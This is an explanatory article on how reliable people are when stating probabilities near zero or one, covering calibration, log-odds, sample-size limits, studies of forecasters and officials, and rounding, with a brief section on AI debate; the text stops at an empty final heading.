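# Human reliability when stating probabilities near zero or one

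## Extreme probabilities and how they can be checked

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, for how likely a claim is to be true. Some probabilities are calculated, like the chance of winning a lottery. Many others are people's judgments, as when a doctor calls a diagnosis 80 per cent likely, an engineer gives a valve a one in a million chance of failing, or a witness says she is certain. An extreme probability is close to either end of the range, roughly below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. Both ends raise the same problem, because a 99.9 per cent chance that a claim is true is also a 0.1 per cent chance that it is false.

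Psychologists and statisticians have asked for decades how reliable people are when they state probabilities near zero or one. The question now matters to AI researchers too, because debate, a proposed method for supervising powerful AI systems, relies on human judgment at the bottom of long arguments, where small errors can matter a great deal.

### Calibration

A single probability is nearly impossible to grade. Someone who gives a claim 70 per cent and then learns that it is false has not necessarily made a mistake, because three in ten such claims should be false. Errors are easier to detect across many probabilities. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, imagined a judge who gives 70 per cent to 10,000 independent claims, of which only 25 turn out to be true. That judge's probabilities are plainly wrong, and psychologists would say they lack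 calibration.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 90 per cent, 90 per cent are true. If fewer are true, the person is overconfident; if more are true, underconfident. To measure this, an experimenter collects a large number of answers to questions with known solutions, sorts them by the probability stated, and works out what share of each group is true. For an imaginary judge with 1,000 answers, the result might look like this:

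| Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 70% | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 99% | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| 100% | 100 | 95 | 95% |

This judge is about right at 60 and 70 per cent but overconfident from 80 per cent upwards, with the widest gap at 90. Of the claims stated at 90 per cent, 40 are false, when only 20 should be. No claim stated at 100 per cent should be false, so each of the five false claims in the bottom row is a false certainty, meaning a claim stated at 100 per cent that is false or one stated at 0 per cent that is true.

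Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A person who answers true-or-false questions by flipping a coin, and gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated, but the answers provide no information about which statements are true.

A common score for calibration, which Lichtenstein and colleagues credit to Allan Murphy, is a poor guide at the extremes. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *r* and the share of claims that were true *c* in each row, weighted by the row's number of claims *n*: (1/N) Σ n(r − c)². A perfect score is 0, and the judge in the table gets 0.0033. About three-fifths of that comes from the 90 per cent row, and less than a tenth from the row with the five false certainties. A judge who says 99.9999 per cent when 99.9 would have been right understates the risk of error a thousandfold, but this adds at most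 a millionth to the score.

### Odds and log-odds

The percentage scale makes large differences between extreme probabilities look small. Raising the probability of a claim from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it reduces the chance that the claim is false from one in a thousand to one in a million.

Odds make differences between extreme probabilities easier to see. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 99.9 per cent becomes 999 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Researchers use them in studies of how people estimate probabilities, such as *Dissecting Bayes*. With base-10 logarithms, each tenfold change in the odds changes the log-odds by 1.

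| Probability | Chance of being wrong | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 3.00 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | 4.00 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 to 1 | 6.00 |
| 100% | none | infinite | infinite |

Unlikely claims have the same log-odds with a minus sign, so a one in a million chance sits at −6.

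The log scale also measures how much evidence a change of mind needs. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which adds a fixed number of steps on the log scale. Evidence that is a thousand times likelier if the claim is true adds three steps, enough to move a person from 50 per cent to 99.9. Moving from 99.9 to 99.9999 takes just as much evidence again. Someone who makes that second move without learning anything that strong is claiming more certainty than the new evidence supports.

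On the log-odds scale, zero and 100 per cent are infinitely far from every other probability, so no finite amount of evidence can move a person to either value or away from it. Statisticians therefore have a maxim, Cromwell's rule, that reserves zero for logical falsehoods and 100 per cent for logical truths.

Log-odds are also useful for describing distorted estimates. *Dissecting Bayes* uses a model from earlier work by Zhang and Maloney, in which the log-odds of a person's estimate are a weighted average of the true log-odds and the log-odds of a fixed anchor. For example, if the two weights are equal and the anchor is 50 per cent, a person would estimate a true probability of one in a million as one in a thousand, and a true probability of one in a thousand as about 3 per cent.

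### Three different failings

People can go wrong at the extremes by being certain too often, feeling no doubt when they should have some. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) that untrained volunteers were right on only 85 per cent of the answers they had marked as certain.

People can also hold a sensible belief but report a number that does not match it. Someone who is 99.7 per cent sure but must answer in whole percentages will write 100. Others write 100 to mean "no doubt worth mentioning", misread the question, or lower their answer to look modest. In the same experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 questions to eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including themselves, and two of the eight never answered 100 per cent. It is hard to tell from the answers whether those two were less certain or only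 reported less certainty.

Some people have no settled sense of whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions of rare disasters, describes this problem in a notice about its work, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The institute says that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it. If that is right, asking people about a probability changes their answer, and they may have no definite belief to report.

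All of these causes could produce the same five false certainties in the table, but they need different remedies. A warning about overconfidence might help someone who is certain too often. It won't help someone whose form didn't allow an answer of 99.7 per cent. That person needs a better response scale (the format in which a person must answer, such as percentages, odds or "1 in X"). For someone with no feeling for small probabilities, a finer scale may only add digits to their answers without making them more accurate.

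### How many cases a check takes

Counting a judge's errors over a few hundred answers will show whether claims made at 70 per cent are roughly right. This test is much weaker for a judge who claims to be wrong only once in a thousand times on some kind of question, because errors are then so rare that a run without any proves little.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/n when *n* is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher error rate would produce no errors less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death to use this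 rule, because a lack of deaths so far does not mean there is no risk.

To support a claim that the chance of error is one in a thousand, a judge needs about 3,000 cases without an error. A claim of one in a million needs about three million, and no number of cases is enough to support a claim of 100 per cent certainty. At one question every 30 seconds, eight hours a day, 3,000 questions take about three days and three million take more than twelve years of working days.

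These figures assume that the judge makes no errors. A judge whose true error rate is one in a thousand would make three errors in 3,000 cases on average, and has only a 5 per cent chance of making none. To have a three in four chance of making none, the judge would need a true error rate of about one in ten thousand. A single error raises the number of cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,700.

Refuting an extreme probability takes far less data than confirming one. Suppose a judge gives each of a thousand independent answers a one in a million chance of being wrong, and one of them is wrong. If the judge's number were right, only about one in a thousand such sets of answers would contain an error. Experiments can therefore detect severe overconfidence at the extremes, but they can rarely show that someone is reliable there.

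Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, applies the same arithmetic to a person's own beliefs in the essay *Infinite Certainty*. Yudkowsky argues that being 99.99 per cent confident means claiming that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and make roughly one error. He grants that a person might manage this for statements like "2 + 2 = 4" but doubts it for ones like "53 is a prime number". One objection is that anybody making 10,000 statements would get careless, and a slip in the seven-thousandth is no evidence against the first. That seems correct, but it also means there is no practical way to test the confidence in the first statement.

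Independence is hard to achieve because one mistaken belief can affect many answers. A person who has confused two countries will get every question about them wrong, so 3,000 questions may contain far fewer than 3,000 separate chances to fail. Independence also matters for calibration in general. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that people who get no feedback on outcomes between judgments should expect to be well calibrated on events they regard as interchangeable only if they also regard those events as independent. Nobody had tested that condition in the earlier experiments, but Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the findings of overconfidence would still hold.

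Researchers have usually obtained large numbers of answers by pooling those of many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that calibration is a property of individuals, that pooling can hide differences between them, and that a few deceptive questions put to everybody can distort the result (such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia). Experimenters also pool neighbouring probabilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff grouped all answers from 90 to 99 per cent together in their calibration curves. This is reasonable with 500 questions per person, but it hides a tenfold difference in the implied chance of being wrong, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

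Prior knowledge, as well as counts, can provide evidence about a rare event. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so by the 3/n rule the risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. Someone who expected the new agent to be similar, and was already 95 per cent sure that its risk was below 0.75 per cent, should put the next patient's chance of a reaction at about 0.02 per cent. This estimate is much lower because it uses prior knowledge, so it is only as reliable as that knowledge. Starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral gave upper bounds from nearly zero to 1.8 per cent for the same 167 patients.

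Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If one takes that record at face value and sets the false-positive rate at zero, she certainly had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead combined the record with medical experts' knowledge of the test and estimated a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000. Since only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, this gave a probability of about 5 per cent that she had it.

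### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the more true and useful information, and this decision determines the reward. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to dispute, rather than every argument about Alaska and Bali. For larger questions, one debater can break its claim into subclaims and the other can choose one to dispute, until they reach something simple enough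 for a person to judge. Irving and colleagues hope that lying will be harder than refuting a lie, but they treat this as a question to be tested by experiment.

Small errors matter in a debate because a conclusion can depend on a single subclaim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that depends on whether a majority of 99 published papers support it. If a debater counts exactly 50 in favour, one mistake among those 50 overturns the claim. Errors also add up over a long argument. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an argument with a thousand subclaims will contain about one mistake on average, while at one in a million there would be about one mistake in every thousand such arguments.

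## How often people are wrong when they say they are certain

*Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) reports a series of experiments on how often American volunteers were wrong when they felt certain. Others have since studied the same question among national security officials and amateur forecasters. In these studies, usually well over one in ten certain answers were wrong. A few professions have much better records, but mostly for less extreme probabilities.

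### Trivia questions and million-to-one odds

In Experiment 1, 361 people in four groups answered general-knowledge questions, with a different format for each group. For a question about absinthe, which is a liqueur, the first group would complete the sentence "Absinthe is a ..." and give the probability that their answer was right. The second group would read that absinthe is a precious stone and give the probability that this was true. The third and fourth groups would see both answers, liqueur and precious stone. People in the third group would pick the answer they thought likelier and give it a probability from 50 to 100 per cent, while people in the fourth would give the first answer listed a probability from 0 to 100 per cent.

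People gave a probability of 100 per cent for roughly 14 to 22 per cent of the questions, depending on which of the four formats they were given, and they gave 0 per cent about as often when the format allowed it. Between 17 and 30 per cent of these certain answers were wrong. The error rate was lowest when people had to come up with their own answer and highest when they judged a single statement.

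The percentage scale might have caused some of these errors, so people in Experiments 2 to 4 gave odds instead. They could write 100 to 1 if they were fairly sure, or a million to 1 if they had no real doubt. In Experiment 2, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States. Experiment 3 used the same kind of question with new people, who first heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration. Experiment 4 used general-knowledge questions again. The table shows the share of answers that were right at four of the odds people used.

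| Stated odds | Share that should be right | Causes of death | Causes of death, after lecture | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 87% | 80% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% | 92% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 96% | 94% |

When people gave odds of a million to one that an answer was right, they were wrong on about 1 in 10 answers in Experiment 2, 1 in 25 in Experiment 3 and 1 in 17 in Experiment 4.

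In all three experiments, people were right more often when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave 100 to 1, but the improvement was much smaller than those odds implied. The stated odds grew ten-thousandfold, which is four units on a base-10 log-odds scale. In Experiment 2, the actual odds of being right grew from about 2.7 to 1 to 9 to 1, or about half a unit, and the growth was almost the same in the other two experiments.

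Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people mean the long odds they write down by offering participants a bet on all the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. Participants would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. They would also draw one poker chip per answer from a bag in which 2 per cent of the chips were red, and receive a dollar for each red chip. Odds of 50 to 1 imply an error rate of about 2 per cent, so a participant whose odds were accurate would roughly break even on answers given those odds and come out ahead on answers given longer odds. A participant with the error rates in the general-knowledge column, about one in eight overall, would pay out about six dollars for every dollar received.

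Most people who were offered the bet were willing to take it, even in the last experiment, where it was for real money. The stakes were only a few dollars, and some people may have played for fun, but it is hard to believe that they thought their odds were nonsense.

Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that people overlook how much of their knowledge is guesswork. People fill gaps in memory and perception by inference, and the result can feel like something they remember. For example, someone who has seen a lot of news about murders may feel certain that murder kills more Americans than suicide, which is false, without noticing that they inferred it from the news. The explanation is plausible, although random slips and misleading questions could also account for some of the errors.

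### National security officials

National security officials judge uncertain claims as part of their job, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 of them at four institutions that teach senior officers and civilian officials, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. They came from more than forty countries, and nearly three quarters were active-duty military.

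Each official judged 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Between 2015 and 2023 the officials made 63,130 judgments on more than 250 questions. Participation was above 90 per cent in most groups, so the results do not come only from officials who enjoy this kind of test.

The officials were severely overconfident. Of the statements they rated 90 per cent likely to be true, 57 per cent were true, and of those they rated 95 per cent likely, 62 per cent were true. Of those they rated 10 per cent likely, 32 per cent were true. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took one of the same surveys and did about as badly. Professional experience seems to have improved calibration very little, at least on this kind of test.

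Officials gave 6,835 answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, about one in seven of their numerical answers. More than 25 per cent of these answers, over 1,700, were wrong. That error rate is close to the worst results of the 1977 volunteers.

On the statements they felt surest about, the officials would have had a better Brier score if they had answered 50 per cent every time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. An answer given with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so a set of such answers scores worse than 0.25 if more than a quarter of them are wrong.

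The same was true of most officials across all their answers. The average score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. The officials did have relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they lost the value of that knowledge by being too confident. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50 per cent.

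Officials were less reliable when they believed a statement than when they disbelieved it. Some answered with terms from a US intelligence list instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time, while statements they gave a "remote chance" were true only 12 per cent of the time, although the two terms express equal confidence.

The wording of the questions could have caused this gap, so Friedman ran an experiment in which half the officials judged a statement and the other half judged its reverse. For example, one half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent, and they exceeded 100 for 244 of the questions. How certain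 a person is of a claim can therefore depend on which version of it they are asked about. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked about.

These were quick answers to a survey. Friedman warns that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and reads the results as a measure of intuition. A formal intelligence assessment goes through drafts and reviews that might catch a false certainty. But Friedman notes that first impressions influence later analysis, and that officials often have to decide before there is time for that analysis. Of the judgments, 2,546 were forecasts about future events, and the overconfidence was even larger on those.

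### A forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project gave people far better conditions. Its researchers recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The volunteers could take their time, look things up and change their forecasts as often as they liked. They received regular scores, and most spent several hours a week on the work. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these people made over three years on 344 questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope.

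Overall, the forecasters were close to perfectly calibrated. They gave their favoured outcome an average probability of 65.4 per cent, and it happened 63.3 per cent of the time.

Their certain forecasts were much worse. Over three years, forecasters said 100 per cent in 7.8 per cent of cases, and the outcome happened only 84 per cent of the time. When they said 95 per cent, it happened more often, 90 per cent of the time. An analysis of the first two years, which Friedman cites, puts the 90 per cent figure nearer 85.

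That comes to about 38,600 certain forecasts, of which about 6,200 were wrong. Many of the wrong forecasts concern the same few events, so the number of independent mistakes is much smaller. If every forecast counts equally, the certain ones account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points of average overconfidence.

Forecasts of 100 per cent were least accurate when people made them long before the question closed. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players swinging for a home run. The project published rankings, so some people who were not certain may have forecast 100 per cent in the hope of finishing first, a gamble they would have avoided if they had only wanted a good score. IARPA had also tried to leave out events with less than a 10 per cent or more than a 90 per cent chance of happening, so early certainty was justified on few questions.

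The tournament is less informative about forecasts of 99 per cent, because Moore and colleagues grouped all forecasts from 96 to 100 per cent together in their analysis of timing. This group was generally no more accurate than the group from 86 to 95 per cent. People who said 99 may have done better than people who said 100, but it is impossible to tell from the combined results. The analysis also leaves out the "superforecasters", the most accurate participants, whom the project had moved into separate teams.

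### Weather forecasters, bridge players and intelligence analysts

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated people. Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers with forecasters whom Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied in the 1970s. Those forecasters' predictions of rain for the next day had an average Brier score of 0.13. The volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day.

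Weather forecasters get nearly ideal feedback, because they answer almost the same question every day and learn the result by the next. But their reputation for good calibration rests mainly on less extreme probabilities, and average scores barely reflect mistakes near 0 or 100 per cent. At one forecast a day, a forecaster would need more than eight years to collect the 3,000 error-free cases that would support an error rate below one in a thousand.

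Expert bridge players also do well. When Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, had players estimate the chance that a pair would win the tricks it had contracted for, experts were very well calibrated and amateurs were overconfident. The skill seems to be narrow, though. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their own results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. Their predictions were still too optimistic, even though they knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias.

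Canadian intelligence analysts, by contrast, were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had written for their government between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, which appeared only in internal versions of the reports. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above one half to an event that happened or below one half to one that didn't. On average, events were about 7.6 percentage points more predictable than the analysts' probabilities implied.

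To correct this caution, Mandel and Barnes then replaced each probability *f* with fᵃ/(fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ), which multiplies its log-odds by *a*. The forecasts fitted the outcomes best when *a* was 2.2. With that value, a forecast of 9 out of 10 becomes just over 99 per cent, which rounds to 10 on the analysts' scale, and a forecast of 1 out of 10 becomes just under 1 per cent, which rounds to 0. The correction reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

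This is the best evidence that some people should give more extreme probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about certainty. Mandel and Barnes fitted one value of *a* to the whole scale, so the result does not mean that 99 per cent of the forecasts at 9 out of 10 came true. Changing all of those forecasts to 10 would turn every one that failed into a false certainty. The formula leaves forecasts of 0 and 10 unchanged, so a good fit elsewhere on the scale does not show that they are reliable. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

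These analysts were much more cautious than Friedman's officials, who were answering a quick survey. A manager reviewed every forecast the analysts made, colleagues often contributed, and the analysts had to defend their conclusions to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability encouraged caution. They also point out that the analysts were most underconfident on the hardest and most important questions, whereas people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder.

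A less flattering explanation is that the analysts were right so often that they had little room for overconfidence. Mandel made this point about the Canadian results in the magazine Policy Options. Someone who is right 94 per cent of the time can be overconfident by at most 6 percentage points on average, even if they are certain of everything. The analysts also wrote their own forecasts, while the officials had to answer whatever the survey asked.

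The scoring could also have made the forecasters seem more accurate than they were. Mandel and Barnes left out the forecasts with numbers that were too vague to judge as true or false, which were about 20 per cent of them, and forecasts that used words like "could" or "might" without a number. Adding the first group back with partial scores worsened the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090, and adding the second group at 50 per cent worsened it to 0.097, though both scores are still very good.

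A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, comes closer to testing high confidence. Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted the wording of 2,013 forecasts into probabilities and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. Forecasts at or below 5 per cent, or at or above 95, were calibrated no differently from the rest. This is reassuring about the analysts' strong statements, but a well-calibrated forecaster who says 95 per cent is still wrong one time in 20, and it is hard to distinguish 99 per cent from 99.9 when the numbers are converted from phrases.

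Other intelligence services may not resemble the Canadian one. Friedman describes one study of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were overconfident at first and improved over time, and another of 99 American forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Most services could not say which pattern fits them because they do not track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

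### What a short training can change

Several of these researchers tried to reduce overconfidence by telling people about it. After the 20-minute lecture in Experiment 3 of *Knowing with Certainty*, the four long odds in the table made up less than 20 per cent of all answers, compared with nearly 40 per cent in Experiment 2. The answers given those odds were also right more often. But people still gave odds of a million to one 47 times, and two of those answers were wrong. If the odds had been accurate, even one error in 47 answers would have been extremely unlikely.

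Friedman tested a much shorter intervention, which took two minutes on average. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the results and learned that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not get the information, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50 per cent, compared with 28 for the other group, and this added caution explains about nine-tenths of the improvement.

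That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but the average official still scored worse than someone who answers 50 per cent to everything. Because each official took only one survey, the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts. The average score also cannot show whether officials were wrong less often when they claimed certainty or were just more careful with their answers at 70 and 80 per cent.

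The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that the effects of training can last. It randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training on probabilities and the danger of overconfidence, including a practice test with feedback. It also assigned some to work alone and others to online teams of about 15, whose members could compare forecasts and criticise each other's reasons. The table shows how far each group's confidence exceeded its accuracy, in percentage points.

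| | No training | One hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The benefit of training lasted the whole forecasting year. Many hours of practice had also helped in earlier experiments, but Moore and colleagues note that those gains faded and did not carry over well to other tasks. Regular scores may have helped preserve the benefit in the tournament. Experience alone did little, since people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first.

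Training did not make forecasts reliable when people said they were certain. In all four groups, accuracy fell as confidence approached 100 per cent, even among forecasters who had an hour of training and worked in teams.

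## How much of the error is noise, rounding or choice of questions

In the 1990s a number of psychologists argued that much false certainty comes from the way researchers collect and sort answers, rather than from people overestimating what they know. Someone with perfectly sound beliefs would still be wrong on some certain answers if she occasionally slipped when reporting them, rounded 97 per cent up to 100, or faced a quiz with more than its share of trick questions. These objections explain a good deal of ordinary overconfidence, but less of the overconfidence people show when they say they are certain.

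### Random error

Experiments where the true probability of each event was known had usually found people's estimates too cautious, while calibration studies, which start from the stated probability, had usually found people overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found both patterns in the same data, depending on whether the analysis started from the stated probabilities or the true ones. They then reproduced both patterns with a model in which people hold true judgments but random error disturbs their answers.

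Suppose a judge knows the correct probability for each of 1,000 claims, which is 90 per cent for 800 of them and 99.9 per cent for the other 200. She is careless when she writes her answers down and gives a tenth of the claims in each group the other group's number.

| | Claims that deserve 90% | Claims that deserve 99.9% | Total | Expected false claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 90% | 720 | 20 | 740 | 72.0 | 9.7% |
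| Stated 99.9% | 80 | 180 | 260 | 8.2 | 3.1% |

The claims she marks 99.9 per cent are false about 31 times in a thousand, when they should be false only once. Nearly all of the false ones come from the 80 claims she should have marked 90 per cent. The error rate among the claims she does mark 90 per cent hardly changes, because the 20 misplaced claims among them are almost all true.

When the same answers are sorted by the correct probability of each claim, she looks too cautious at the top of the scale, although her beliefs have not changed. She gives an average of 98.9 per cent to the 200 claims whose correct probability is 99.9 per cent, which implies a chance of error 11 times the correct one.

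A few misplaced claims can greatly raise the top group's error rate, because a claim that deserves 90 per cent is a hundred times as likely to be false as one that deserves 99.9. If the judge slipped on one claim in a hundred, her 99.9 per cent answers would be wrong almost five times as often as they should be. To keep their error rate within twice the stated rate, she could slip no more than about once in 400 claims. If the top group deserved a one in a million chance of error, the limit would be about one slip in 400,000.

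Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, object that the oldest measure of overconfidence doesn't depend on sorting. It is the average stated probability minus the share of answers that were right. If people are overconfident by this measure, the direction of the analysis can't be the reason.

That is a fair reply about overconfidence in general, but errors at the extremes barely affect this measure or the calibration score. The careless judge's strongest claims fail 31 times as often as they should, yet she states 92.6 per cent on average and is right 92.0 per cent of the time, a gap of only 0.6 points.

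### Rare causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found what looks like the opposite mistake. They told volunteers how many Americans died each year from one cause, such as motor accidents (about 50,000), and asked them to estimate the deaths from about 40 others. People overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones such as stroke and heart disease.

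People who overestimate deaths from botulism make a small probability too large, whereas people who are certain of a wrong answer underestimate the small probability that they are mistaken. The same circle of researchers reported both results, and two of the experiments in *Knowing with Certainty* also used causes of death.

Differences in how the studies sort their data account for part of the contradiction. The lethal-events study groups risks by the true number of deaths and averages people's estimates, while calibration studies group them by the estimates. A tiny risk also leaves far more room for error above it than below. If a person estimates a risk by recalling cases, and misremembers one case in a hundred as its opposite, a true risk of one in a thousand becomes an estimate of about 1.1 per cent on average, 11 times too high. Yet some of the risks that noisy judges put at one in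 a thousand would be much larger risks that they had underestimated, so the average risk in that group could be higher than one in a thousand.

Noise does not fully reconcile the two findings. Errors that go equally far in both directions cancel out when researchers average many people's estimates, so noise can raise the average for botulism only if something keeps the low errors smaller than the high ones. Noise should also affect estimates for equally common causes of death equally, but the errors for such causes differed. People judged accidents and diseases to be about equally deadly, when diseases killed around 15 times as many people. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues suspected that dramatic deaths are easier to remember and get more news coverage, which would bias estimates however carefully people reported them.

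### Rounding

The best data on rounding come from the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans every two years about the chances of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. Respondents can give any whole number from 0 to 100. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence that they round, some much more than others.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied rounding in seven waves of the survey, from 2002 to 2014. When asked for their chance of living to 75 or more, 22 per cent of people said 50, another 20 per cent said 0 or 100, and only 1.4 per cent gave a number that was not a multiple of five. When asked for their chance of leaving any inheritance, 76 per cent said 0 or 100. The 2014 survey had up to 31 such questions, and more than four in five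 people never answered with a number from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99.

About half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5 per cent did the reverse. But these finer answers were usually 5 or 95 per cent instead of 10 or 90, which is still far too coarse to express a probability of one in a thousand.

Manski and Molinari suggest treating each answer as a range, whose width depends on how the person has answered other questions. An answer of 100 per cent could mean anything from 97.5 per cent upwards if the person uses only multiples of five, from 95 if they use only multiples of ten, and from 75 if they only ever say 0, 50 or 100.

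These ranges limit how much false certainty rounding can explain. If people's beliefs are otherwise accurate, those who round to the nearest ten will be wrong on at most 5 per cent of the answers they mark as certain. Only the coarsest rounders could reach 25 per cent, the error rate of Friedman's security officials, and only if their unrounded beliefs were always at the bottom of the range. In 2014 about 5 per cent of people in the Health and Retirement Study answered that coarsely.

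Rounding also can't explain the errors that volunteers in *Knowing with Certainty* made at odds of a million to one, because they were answering in odds and didn't need to round up to certainty.

Answers of 50 per cent can distort estimates of rare events even more than rounding does. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed suspiciously many answers of exactly 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, the excess appeared when people had to come up with their own number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options written out. Some people apparently write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in "I have no idea".

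A few people who answer 50 per cent because they don't know can distort an average. If 95 people out of 100 correctly put a risk at 0.1 per cent and the other five answer 50 per cent, the average is 2.6 per cent, 26 times too high. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people generally exaggerate small risks.

Answers of 0 and 100 may also be approximations. Giustinelli and colleagues describe a conjecture by other economists that people often have a range of probabilities in mind and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the one they find most plausible. On that view, a person who answers 100 per cent would be giving their best guess at a probability they are unsure of, not claiming that error is impossible.

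A round number is poor evidence of how much a person knows, even when people explain why they gave it. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) used a German survey in which 2,972 households divided 100 per cent among possible rates of inflation. Of these households, 92 per cent used only multiples of five. Asked why they had given round numbers, 41 per cent said the numbers were what they actually expected, 24 per cent wanted to keep the answer simple and only 14 per cent said they were unsure. Those who said they were unsure gave forecasts no more spread out than everyone else's.

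### Trick questions

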